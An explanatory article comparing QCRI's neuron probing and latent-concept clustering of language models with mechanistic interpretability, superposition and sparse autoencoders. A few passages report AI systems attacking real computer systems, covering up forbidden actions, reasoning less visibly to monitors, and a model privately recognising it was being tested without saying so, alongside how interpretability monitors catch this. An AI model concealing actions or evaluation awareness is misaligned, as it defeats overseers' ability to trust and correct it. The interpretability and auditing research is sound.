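# Nadir Durrani's work on neurons and latent concepts, compared with mechanistic interpretability

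## What did Nadir Durrani and the QCRI group set out to learn?

Nadir Durrani is a computer scientist at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) in Doha who studies what neural language models learn about language and where inside the model they store it. A language model turns each word it reads into long lists of numbers. Programmers don't decide what those numbers mean, and interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Durrani has worked on this problem since 2017 with Fahim Dalvi, Hassan Sajjad and various other co-authors. They first asked what a whole list of numbers contains, then what single numbers contain, and then whether changing those numbers changes what the model writes. Mechanistic interpretability, a research community with close ties to AI safety, asks related questions with different tools. The two literatures use several of the same words, including "neuron",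 with different meanings.

Durrani came to the subject from machine translation. Durrani's *cv* lists a master's thesis in Lahore on splitting Urdu text into words, a doctorate at the University of Stuttgart (2008 to 2012) on a translation model that handles differences in word order, and a postdoc at the University of Edinburgh until 2014. There Durrani worked under Philipp Koehn on statistical machine translation, which learned phrase correspondences from counts over bilingual text. Durrani joined QCRI as a scientist in 2015 and became a senior scientist in 2021. HBKU's staff page, *Dr. Nadir Durrani*, confirms the senior post. The job still includes translation, speech synthesis and software for Arabic alongside interpretability.

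The group's first questions reflect that background. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) repeats an old view in translation research that a good translation system must account for word forms, grammatical structure and meaning. Engineers had built some of that linguistic knowledge into older systems by hand. Neural systems were trained only on pairs of sentences, and it was an open question whether they had learned any grammar.

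The group's interpretability project is called NeuroX. QCRI's *What is NeuroX?* lists Durrani, Dalvi, Sajjad (now at Dalhousie University in Canada) and Basel Mousi as the core team. Past collaborators from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) include James Glass, Yonatan Belinkov and Anthony Bau, who was then an undergraduate. Belinkov is first author of the 2017 paper that began the series, and Bau is first author of the 2019 paper on controlling a translation model through its neurons.

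NeuroX is also a set of programs. A Python library extracts activations, trains probes and selects neurons. A graphical tool, Model Explorer, lets users find important neurons in a model and switch them off or set them to other values. A web tool, NxPlain, explains individual predictions. The researchers have also released their data, including about 39,000 groups of words from several models, which they labelled with ChatGPT.

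QCRI's publication list gives the order of the work. Three papers in 2017 tested whole representations inside translation models for information about word forms, parts of speech and meaning. In 2019 the group turned to single neurons with *What is one grain of sand in the desert?* and Bau and colleagues' *Identifying and controlling important neurons in neural machine translation*. Neuron papers continued into January 2024. Most of the later ones studied general language models, while the 2024 paper, by Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali, studied speech models. From 2022, starting with *Discovering latent concepts learned in BERT*, the group also clustered word representations without fixing the categories beforehand. In 2025 Boughorbel, Dalvi, Durrani and Hawasly compared language models using crosscoders, a tool from mechanistic interpretability that learns one shared dictionary for two or more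 models. The latest work is on steering, which means changing activations while a model runs. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, a July 2026 paper that cites the group's neuron studies, tries steering on Arabic dialects.

### Layers, neurons and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, followed by a feed-forward network (also called an MLP), which works on each token separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write a layer as x′ = x + attention(x), and then x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′), leaving out some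 rescaling steps. The running total x is called the residual stream. Because the parts only add to it, an analyst can split the model's final prediction into the contributions of its components.

An activation is the number that a neuron outputs for a given token. Definitions of a neuron vary, and Sajjad and colleagues use "the output of a single dimension from any neural network component". The group has studied BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018, at length. Under this definition, the output of one BERT-base layer has 768 neurons and the output of one attention head has 64. Sajjad and colleagues add that other authors call the same thing a feature, an expert or a unit. This can confuse people who read work from both fields, because in mechanistic interpretability a "feature" is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one concept.

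In much of mechanistic interpretability, a neuron is one hidden unit of the feed-forward network. The unit takes the dot product of the incoming vector x′ with its input weights k, then applies a nonlinear function σ to get its activation, s = σ(x′·k). It then multiplies its output weights v by s and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe the unit this way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, as one fixed vector scaled by an amount that depends on the context.

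The difference matters because a claim such as "neurons respond to one concept" could hold for the hidden units of a model and fail for the positions of its layer outputs. For example, the 300th of the 768 numbers in a BERT layer's output is, apart from the rescaling, a sum of what attention and many feed-forward units have added to position 300 in this layer and the layers below. A single feed-forward unit can also add to all 768 positions at once. The QCRI definition covers both hidden units and output positions, and the survey reviews work by Dai and colleagues on facts stored in feed-forward units, so a reader has to check which numbers the researchers used in each experiment.

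The survey loosely defines a concept as a group of words that share a linguistic property. The property may be superficial (the ending "ed"), grammatical (gerunds) or semantic (names of cities). One word belongs to many concepts at once. In the survey's sample sentence, "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", "Obama" is a proper noun under one labelling scheme and a person under another.

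To find out whether a model's activations carry such a property, the group trains a probe. It runs labelled sentences through the model, records the activations for every word, and fits a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the label from the activations alone. If the classifier does well, the activations contain the information, unless the classifier has simply memorized which words carry which label. Sajjad and colleagues describe two checks for memorization. One repeats the experiment on neurons with random values, and the other uses control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary, so a probe can score well only by memorizing them.

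A more basic limit of probes, which the survey acknowledges, is that a model can contain information it doesn't use. Researchers usually address this through ablation, setting chosen activations to zero or another fixed value and measuring what gets worse. In *What is one grain of sand in the desert?* and the 2020 study of pre-trained models, the group ablated neurons in the probing classifier, which tests whether the probe had ranked the right neurons for its own task. Bau and colleagues ablated neurons in the translation model itself and found that removing the top-ranked ones hurt translation far more than removing random ones. Only ablation in the model itself provides evidence about what the model relies on, and Sajjad and colleagues concede that most neuron studies up to then had left out such causal tests.

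### Two sets of aims

Most of the early work was descriptive. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues asked four questions: whether individual neurons capture linguistic information, which parts of a network learn more about which phenomena, how concentrated or spread out the information is, and how different architectures compare. They started from categories that linguists already use to describe language, such as tense or part of speech, and looked for where a model stores them.

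The group also had practical aims. Sajjad and colleagues open by saying that neural networks are black boxes, which limits their use where fairness, trust and accountability matter as much as accuracy. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2023) also cite fairness and trust as their reason in *NxPlain*. Another goal is to build models that are smaller and need less computation. If many neurons duplicate one another, an engineer can drop most of them. The survey reports that Dalvi and colleagues did this in 2020 for classifiers built on top of language models. For several tasks, they kept under 10% of the neurons and more than 97% of the performance, and computation was up to 6.2 times faster on tasks that label each word.

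Control is the most ambitious goal on the list. Once researchers know which neurons carry a concept, they might change those neurons while the model runs to alter its output, for instance to remove racial or gender bias. The survey describes most of the applied research as preliminary and leaves basic questions open: whether every concept can be manipulated this way, how to find the neurons that permit it, and whether control becomes harder when a concept is spread over many neurons. Another open question is whether sparse or disentangled models would be easier to control.

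Mechanistic interpretability has a different goal, which is to explain a model's computation. Zhang and colleagues describe it as reverse-engineering a model into components that people can understand. The result is typically a circuit, a small part of the network that still produces the behaviour under study when the researcher disables everything else. A probe can locate past tense in layer 5 without showing how the model arrives at a past-tense verb, whereas a circuit is supposed to show those steps.

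The QCRI group and mechanistic interpretability researchers also focus on different harms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, includes monitoring and auditing AI systems for unsafe cognition among the field's goals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents its interpretability research as a way to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. The QCRI papers focus on systems that treat people unfairly or whose decisions cannot be explained, which is a different problem from a model concealing its reasons from its developers. The sources consulted contain no statement by Durrani on superposition, mechanistic interpretability or AI safety.

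The two programmes have since become more alike, mostly because mechanistic interpretability has changed. Zhang and colleagues complain that earlier reviews treated the field as an observational science, and they reorganize it around intervention, which means locating the component responsible for a behaviour, steering it, and improving the model. Under improvement they list fairness and bias, safety, and more efficient training and inference. Apart from the emphasis on safety, much of this was on the QCRI survey's list five years earlier. The methods overlap too. Zhang and colleagues include probing and ablation alongside circuits, and they recommend following a probe with a causal test, a step Sajjad and colleagues had found missing from most neuron studies. Hinrich Schütze, one of Durrani's doctoral supervisors, is a co-author of the Zhang paper.

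The large laboratories have moved in the same direction. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had shifted over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help advanced AI go well, and that it now measured its progress by empirical feedback. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly tried to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

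Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what models have started to do. Developers have caught many problems by reading a model's output and written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators then want to know what was happening inside the model. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate activations into text have developed faster, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on them, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

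Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe such a tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description, and reward the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used the method and found cases where the model represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. To find these cases with a probe, the auditors would have had to suspect them beforehand and collect labelled examples.

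## Did finding distributed and polysemantic neurons amount to finding superposition?

The QCRI group found that language models often spread one linguistic property over many neurons. Superposition is the more specific idea that a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. The group's experiments did not test for this. A model without superposition can still spread information over many neurons and have single neurons with several roles.

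### Linguistic Correlation Analysis

The group's main method for finding neurons comes from a 2018 paper by Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They studied translation models and language models built from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time.

The method starts with a linear probe. Dalvi and colleagues recorded the activations z for every word in 20,000 sentences, labelled the words with automatic taggers, and trained a logistic regression classifier on the result. The classifier has one weight for every pair of neuron and label, and the probability it gives to label l is proportional to exp(θ_l · z). Training minimizes this loss:

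L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P(lᵢ | zᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

The first term is large when the classifier gives the correct labels a low probability. The other two penalize large weights, and together they are known as an elastic net. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares.

L1 pushes small weights to exactly zero, so it tends to select a few specialized neurons. L2 tends to spread weight among neurons that carry the same information. Suppose two neurons always have identical activations and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 from them. The L1 penalty is the same whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half. The L2 penalty falls from 1 to 0.5 when the weight is split evenly. Dalvi and colleagues used both penalties because they expected to find some properties in single neurons and others in groups.

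Finally, the researchers rank the neurons for each label by the absolute value of their weights. To rank neurons for a whole set of labels, they take each label's top neurons up to a small share of its total weight, then raise that share step by step, adding new neurons in the order they appear. One weakness is that a neuron with large activations needs only a small weight to have the same effect as a neuron with small activations and a large weight. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers, and they cite a recommendation to put all neurons on the same scale first.

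Some of the top neurons had clear roles. Nine of the ten words that most activated neuron 1925 in an English–French model were months, and the tenth was "presidential". The number of important neurons varied with the property, from only a couple for months of the year to several dozen each for nouns, verbs and adjectives, which are open classes that keep gaining new words.

To check the ranking, the group kept only some of the neurons and measured probe accuracy in two ways. They either set all other activations to zero and left the probe unchanged, or trained a new probe on the kept neurons. The figures below are for English part-of-speech tags in the translation model.

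| Neurons kept | Same probe, others set to zero | New probe on kept neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

The zeroing test is partly circular because the neurons are ranked by the probe's own weights, so zeroing the most heavily weighted ones is bound to make the probe perform worse. When the probe is retrained, the gap between the top and bottom 10% of neurons shrinks from 54 points to 8.5, so even the lowest-ranked neurons carry much of the information.

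The accuracies also look less impressive next to a simple baseline. Giving every word its most frequent tag, regardless of context, scores 91.6%. The full probe beats this by only 1.9 points, and the probe retrained on the top 10% falls short of it. The evidence is better for semantic tags, where the probe scored 90.1% against a baseline of 84.2%.

### Layers and redundancy in transformers

In *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023) applied the method to the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They joined the outputs of all 13 layers (including the initial word vectors) into one list of 9,984 neurons per word. For part-of-speech and semantic tags, 5% of these neurons were enough for a retrained probe to come within one percentage point of one using all of them. Marking where phrases begin and end took 10%, and more detailed grammatical labels took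 15%.

Neurons for suffixes were mostly in the first two layers, while those for syntax were mostly in the higher ones. Neurons for linguistic properties were spread more evenly across the layers in BERT than in XLNet. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, the important neurons for these properties were in lower layers than before in RoBERTa and XLNet. Durrani and colleagues think the higher layers had specialized in the new task. BERT did not show this shift.

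They also found much redundancy. In BERT, a probe trained on the best 5% of neurons reached 95.9% on part-of-speech tags. A random 5% gave 94.1%, and the lowest-ranked 5% gave 93.2%. The 2020 study behind the group's smaller, faster classifiers had measured redundancy more directly, by grouping neurons whose activations were highly correlated. Sajjad and colleagues report that 85% of the neurons across the network were redundant, and that an engineer could remove at least 92% for one downstream task.

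However, fine-tuning can change how redundant a model's neurons are. After XLNet was fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, the accuracy of a part-of-speech probe trained on its lowest-ranked neurons fell from 91.2% to 10.4%, while a probe trained on the top neurons still reached 94.7%. The same fine-tuning changed almost nothing in BERT.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

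The 2018 paper offers some evidence on this question, because Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons without linguistic labels. They trained three models for the same task on different parts of the data, then scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. For this cross-model ranking, they assumed that separately trained models would all learn whatever the task requires.

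Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking by setting neurons to zero in the translation model itself and measuring the drop in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Removing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Removing neurons in the order of the part-of-speech or semantic ranking lowered the score less than removing the top cross-model neurons, but more than removing the bottom ones.

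This is weak support for the linguistic rankings. The comparison had no random ordering, which would probably also have landed between the two extremes. BLEU measures overall quality, so we can't tell from a drop whether the model has lost its ability to handle nouns or something else. The experiment does show that the best neurons for predicting grammar are not the ones translation depends on most. Sajjad and colleagues report that neurons for word position, conjunctions and punctuation dominated the cross-model ranking. The position neurons also ranked highest when the group trained a probe to predict position, so the two methods can agree.

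Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov, a co-author of the 2018 paper, pressed the objection in a 2022 paper on the pitfalls of analysing individual neurons. As Durrani and colleagues summarize it, they showed that high probing accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the information is important to the model. They also criticized the usual way of testing a ranking, training a classifier on the chosen neurons, because it favours rankings that came from a similar classifier. Their own method, Probeless, needs no training. It takes a neuron's average activation on words that have the property and subtracts its average on all other words.

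The group has answered parts of this criticism. Since 2020 it has used control tasks to check for memorization. Durrani and colleagues report the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task. For part-of-speech tags in BERT, the difference was 14.5 points with all neurons and 31.8 points with the best 5%, so the smaller probe relied much less on memorizing words. This makes it more likely that the chosen neurons encode the property, but it doesn't show whether BERT uses them.

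Fan, Dalvi, Durrani and Sajjad (2023) addressed the complaint about testing in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*. They compared six methods of ranking neurons and confirmed that classifier accuracy is a poor way to judge them. A classifier using 100 randomly selected neurons from a BERT layer reached 92% accuracy, compared with 96% when Probeless selected the neurons and 98% when a probe with only the L2 penalty did.

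They therefore scored each method by how much its top neurons overlapped with those of the other methods. Probeless did best, followed by Linguistic Correlation Analysis and a probe with only the L1 penalty. In one comparison, Probeless and Linguistic Correlation Analysis shared 66% of their top neurons, whereas random selections shared less than 3% with the other methods. The L2-only probe, which had looked best on accuracy, shared at most 29% with any other method.

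The overlap makes it unlikely that the group's rankings are an artifact of one classifier. But all six methods rely on a statistical link between activations and labels, so they could all select neurons that the model doesn't use. Durrani and colleagues concede in their 2023 paper that the question of whether the model uses these neurons "has been largely unanswered".

### Redundancy and superposition

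Superposition is about how many features fit into a given number of neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) links the idea to several papers, including *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022).

For example, suppose a network has two neurons and needs to store three features. Only two directions can be at right angles in a plane, so the network places the three directions 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). When a feature is active, the network adds its direction to the activations. It reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction.

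| Active features | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network can recover the right answer by replacing negative readings with zero, a common step in neural networks. When two are active, both readings drop to half their correct value. When all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is zero. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are rarely active together. The first neuron responds to all three features, so it is polysemantic, and feature B is spread over both neurons.

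Polysemantic neurons and distributed information can also occur without superposition. Suppose the same two neurons store only two features, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, so each neuron responds to both features and each feature uses both neurons. When both features are active, the activations are (1.41, 0) and both readings are exactly 1. The features don't interfere, because there are only as many features as neurons.

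Redundancy also looks "distributed" when probed, but it uses more neurons than it needs, whereas superposition uses fewer neurons than there are features. If three neurons all carry the same feature, deleting one loses no information. In the 120-degree example, deleting the second neuron leaves B and C with the same value, −0.5, so no classifier can tell them apart.

But the group's redundancy results don't rule out superposition. The 92% figure applies to one task at a time, and the neurons useless for that task may hold features that matter for others. The good results with random neurons are also ambiguous. If a feature's direction runs across thousands of neurons, a random 5% of them will still contain a noisy copy of it, whether or not other features overlap with it.

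To find superposition, the researchers would have had to show that a model holds more features than dimensions, or that features interfere when several are active. They probed 9,984 neurons for only a few dozen part-of-speech tags. Fan and colleagues write that neurons exhibit polysemy, but they list superposition separately and acknowledge that none of the ranking methods explicitly identifies superposition neurons. They add that Probeless cannot find neurons with several functions, and that only the elastic net could do so in theory.

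The group does not claim to have discovered polysemy either. In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues credit Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), who studied LSTMs and found that a few neurons were exclusive to one concept while others captured several. They also use the word "polysemy" loosely. Under the same heading, they mention a neuron that is positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones, but that neuron may track a single concept, tense.

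The transformer results also call for caution because a position in a BERT layer's output need not mean anything by itself. The later parts of a transformer read the residual stream through matrices. If someone rotated the whole stream and adjusted those matrices to match, each position would hold a different mixture of features, as in the tilted example, but the model would produce the same output, apart from complications with the rescaling steps. Training may still favour certain positions, and Durrani and colleagues did find some with clear roles, such as one in RoBERTa that is positive for verbs like "trying" and "considering".

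In a feed-forward network, however, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so rotating the hidden units would change what the model computes. The same is true of the LSTM outputs in the 2018 paper, so its single-neuron results are less open to this objection than the later results for BERT.

### The return to neurons in 2026

Many mechanistic interpretability researchers took polysemantic neurons as a sign of superposition, and built sparse autoencoders to separate the overlapping features. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this interpretation. It returned to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that Cammarata had used to help build the original case for superposition. A well-known neuron in that network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media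 Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the new explanation is that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

Cammarata blames most of the confusion on the network's architecture and on weak tools. After improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions of the network covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than mixing unrelated things together as superposition would predict.

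Cammarata's essay treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as separate halves. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

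Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, followed up with experiments on the feed-forward hidden units of another Qwen model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The QCRI researchers had a similar figure, 92% removable neurons, but they could discard the same neurons for a whole task. Tigges and colleagues removed a different set at each step, depending on the text, so a neuron that is barely active for one word may still be essential for the next. They also found that most neurons had one dominant role, though some were "genuinely polysemantic".

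A single model is a narrow basis for claims about sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so a researcher would have more of them to examine.

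In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, also studied feed-forward hidden units, but looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

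They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people could still interpret them. This agrees with the QCRI group's view that single neurons are worth studying even when information is distributed.

The 2026 results don't validate the QCRI rankings, however. They concern the hidden units of large recent models, while most of the rankings are of layer outputs in LSTMs and BERT-sized transformers. The 2026 researchers also tested neurons by switching them off inside the model, which the QCRI group did for translation models but not in its probing studies of BERT. Probes do keep one advantage, since Shone and Dunlap found in the second part of their post that single neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

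## How do clustered latent concepts differ from sparse autoencoder features?

A probe can find only properties that someone has already labelled. The QCRI group avoided this limit by clustering similar word representations, then asking people, and later ChatGPT, what the words in each cluster had in common. Sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool in mechanistic interpretability, don't need labels either. The main difference is that clustering puts each occurrence of a word in exactly one cluster, while an autoencoder represents it as a sum of several features.

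### Clustering BERT's representations

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, started from 250,000 sentences of news text, or about 5 million tokens. They discarded function words such as "the", words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 tokens. They ran the sentences through BERT and recorded each token's vector at every layer. A token's vector depends on its sentence, so two occurrences of the same word can end up in different clusters.

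They clustered each layer separately. Every token starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges two clusters until 1,000 remain. It chooses the pair by Ward's criterion, which means the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between tokens and the mean of their cluster. For clusters A and B with means μ_A and μ_B, the added amount is:

Δ(A, B) = |A||B| / (|A| + |B|) · ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

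Merging two single tokens at a distance of 2 adds 2 to the total. Merging two ten-token clusters whose means are also 2 apart adds 20, so small groups tend to merge first. The merges form a tree in which two clusters that merge directly with each other are siblings.

Three annotators looked at 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful. The standard was lenient because annotators could invent a new label whenever no existing one fitted. They ended up with 174 labels, 152 of them semantic.

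Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing linguistic categories, and counted a match when 90% of a cluster's tokens belonged to one category. About 30% of the clusters matched a part-of-speech tag and 23% matched a pattern of capitalization. Merging the tags into nine broad classes raised the part-of-speech figure to 50%.

Many clusters were finer than the standard tags. One contained decimal numbers used as percentages, as in "9.6%", and its sibling cluster contained decimals in sums of money, as in "9.6 billion Euros". A part-of-speech tagger labels both as cardinal numbers.

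Some clusters exposed social bias. One grouped "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "Maid", "Nanny" and "housekeeper". It also included "housekeeping" from a sentence that praised welfare staff without indicating anyone's gender. Dalvi and colleagues argue that a system making decisions about people, such as loan approvals, should not rely on such associations. Like probing results, the clusters don't show that any particular prediction depends on these associations.

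### Larger data, automatic labels and explanations

Hierarchical clustering needs the distance between every pair of token vectors. For 200,000 vectors there are about 20 billion pairs, and the method used about 400 GB of memory. Doubling the number of tokens would roughly quadruple the memory needed.

Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, replaced hierarchical clustering with K-Means, an older algorithm that needs less computation. K-Means starts with K centres, assigns each token to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its tokens, and repeats until the centres stop moving. It clustered 906,000 words using 13.6 GB of memory, while hierarchical clustering needed 450 GB for 245,000.

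The cheaper method did not produce worse clusters by the researchers' measures. They calculated the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words belonged to one human-defined category (alignment), and the share of human-defined categories that at least one cluster matched (coverage). For part-of-speech tags in the last layer of BERT, the results were:

| Method | Words | Alignment | Coverage |
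|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| K-Means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| K-Means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% |

However, the researchers had fine-tuned this BERT model to predict the same tags. Clusters therefore score well on this test if they reproduce known categories, but the researchers used clustering to find concepts outside those categories.

Hawasly and colleagues also applied K-Means to Llama-2-7B, a much larger model. When they dropped rare and very common words, coverage fell from 55.6% to 28.9%. The 2022 study filtered out common words more strictly, so it probably missed concepts too.

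Labelling the clusters was the other bottleneck, so Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, gave ChatGPT the words in each cluster and asked for a short label. Human judges found 90.7% of the labels acceptable, and rated them equal to or better than the human labels in 75.5% of cases. The group used this method to label its published collection of clusters from five models.

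ChatGPT tended to give clusters semantic labels even when their words shared only a grammatical form. For example, it labelled a cluster of third-person singular verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles". Only 1.1% of its labels described lexical properties such as abbreviation, compared with 16.7% of the human labels for the same clusters. Anyone who relies on the automatic labels will therefore overestimate how much of the model's organization is semantic. Mousi and colleagues found that giving ChatGPT example sentences fixed some of the errors, and that users can prompt it for specific linguistic properties.

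Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, used clusters to explain individual predictions. Their method, LACOAT, finds the words that most influenced a prediction, assigns each to a cluster from the training data, and asks ChatGPT to describe what the cluster has in common with the input. In a test with 50 examples, annotators said the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases, but that ChatGPT's description helped in only 17.

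They also tested whether the clusters affect the predictions of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model. They subtracted the mean vector of the most relevant cluster from the vector the model uses for its final prediction. This flipped 44% of sentiment predictions and 46% of toxicity predictions, while subtracting random vectors of the same size flipped about 0.1%. On a task that requires comparing two sentences, subtracting the cluster mean flipped only 9% of predictions.

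This is causal evidence, but it may be weak evidence about the specific concept. In the last layer of the sentiment model, 95% of the clusters came almost entirely from sentences of one class, positive or negative. Subtracting the mean of a positive cluster therefore probably removes much of what makes any sentence positive. Subtracting the mean of another cluster in the same class would have been a better control.

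### How a sparse autoencoder represents the same word

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger model. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives its simplest form. An encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z, and a decoder uses z to rebuild h:

z = ReLU(W h + b₁)

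ĥ = D z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and each entry of z gives the amount of that direction to add. Researchers call these entries features or latents. Training adjusts W, D, b₁ and b₂ to minimize:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the same L1 penalty that the QCRI group used in its probes, and it keeps most entries of z at zero. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies, that this penalty also makes the remaining entries too small. Newer designs avoid this by setting the number of active features directly. TopK keeps a fixed number for each input, and BatchTopK sets an average over a batch of inputs.

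In the 2022 study, "9.6" in "9.6%" belongs to the percentage cluster and no other. The cluster itself can carry several labels, such as "number" and "percentage", but they apply to the whole group. An autoencoder might instead represent the word like this (the features and numbers are invented for illustration):

h ≈ b₂ + 3·d(decimal number) + 2·d(percentage) + 1·d(financial news)

To remove the percentage feature, a researcher subtracts 2·d(percentage) from h. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend editing h directly like this. Replacing h with the rebuilt vector would also discard everything the autoencoder failed to capture, which would make the effect of removing the feature hard to isolate.

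A cluster can also provide a direction, as LACOAT's subtraction shows, but that direction is less selective than a sparse autoencoder feature's. The mean of the percentage cluster reflects everything its members share, including being decimal numbers. Subtracting the difference between the means of the percentage and money clusters would be more precise, since what the clusters have in common should roughly cancel out. This works only when the clustering produces a suitable cluster to compare against.

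K-Means is a restricted version of the same idea. It minimizes the same reconstruction error, but allows only one active entry in z and fixes its value at 1. With 1,000 clusters, a word can have 1,000 possible descriptions, whereas 1,000 features with three active at a time give about 166 million combinations, even before counting differences in strength. If models store many features at once, as the idea of superposition assumes, a sum of features is a more natural description than a single cluster.

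Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two common problems that can make features less neat than in the example. In splitting, one concept is divided among several features. In absorption, a specialized feature encodes some of the information that a general feature would otherwise encode. For example, the percentage feature might also encode that "9.6" is a decimal number, leaving the decimal feature at zero. A researcher who saw that zero could wrongly conclude that the model had not represented "9.6" as a decimal.

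Both methods depend on the researcher's choices. The corpus determines which concepts can appear, and the number of clusters or features affects how finely the method divides them. The QCRI group used 400 to 1,000 clusters in these studies, while public autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models have up to about a million features. At that scale, researchers usually rely on a language model for labels, so errors like those Mousi and colleagues found in ChatGPT's labels may also occur in labels for autoencoder features.

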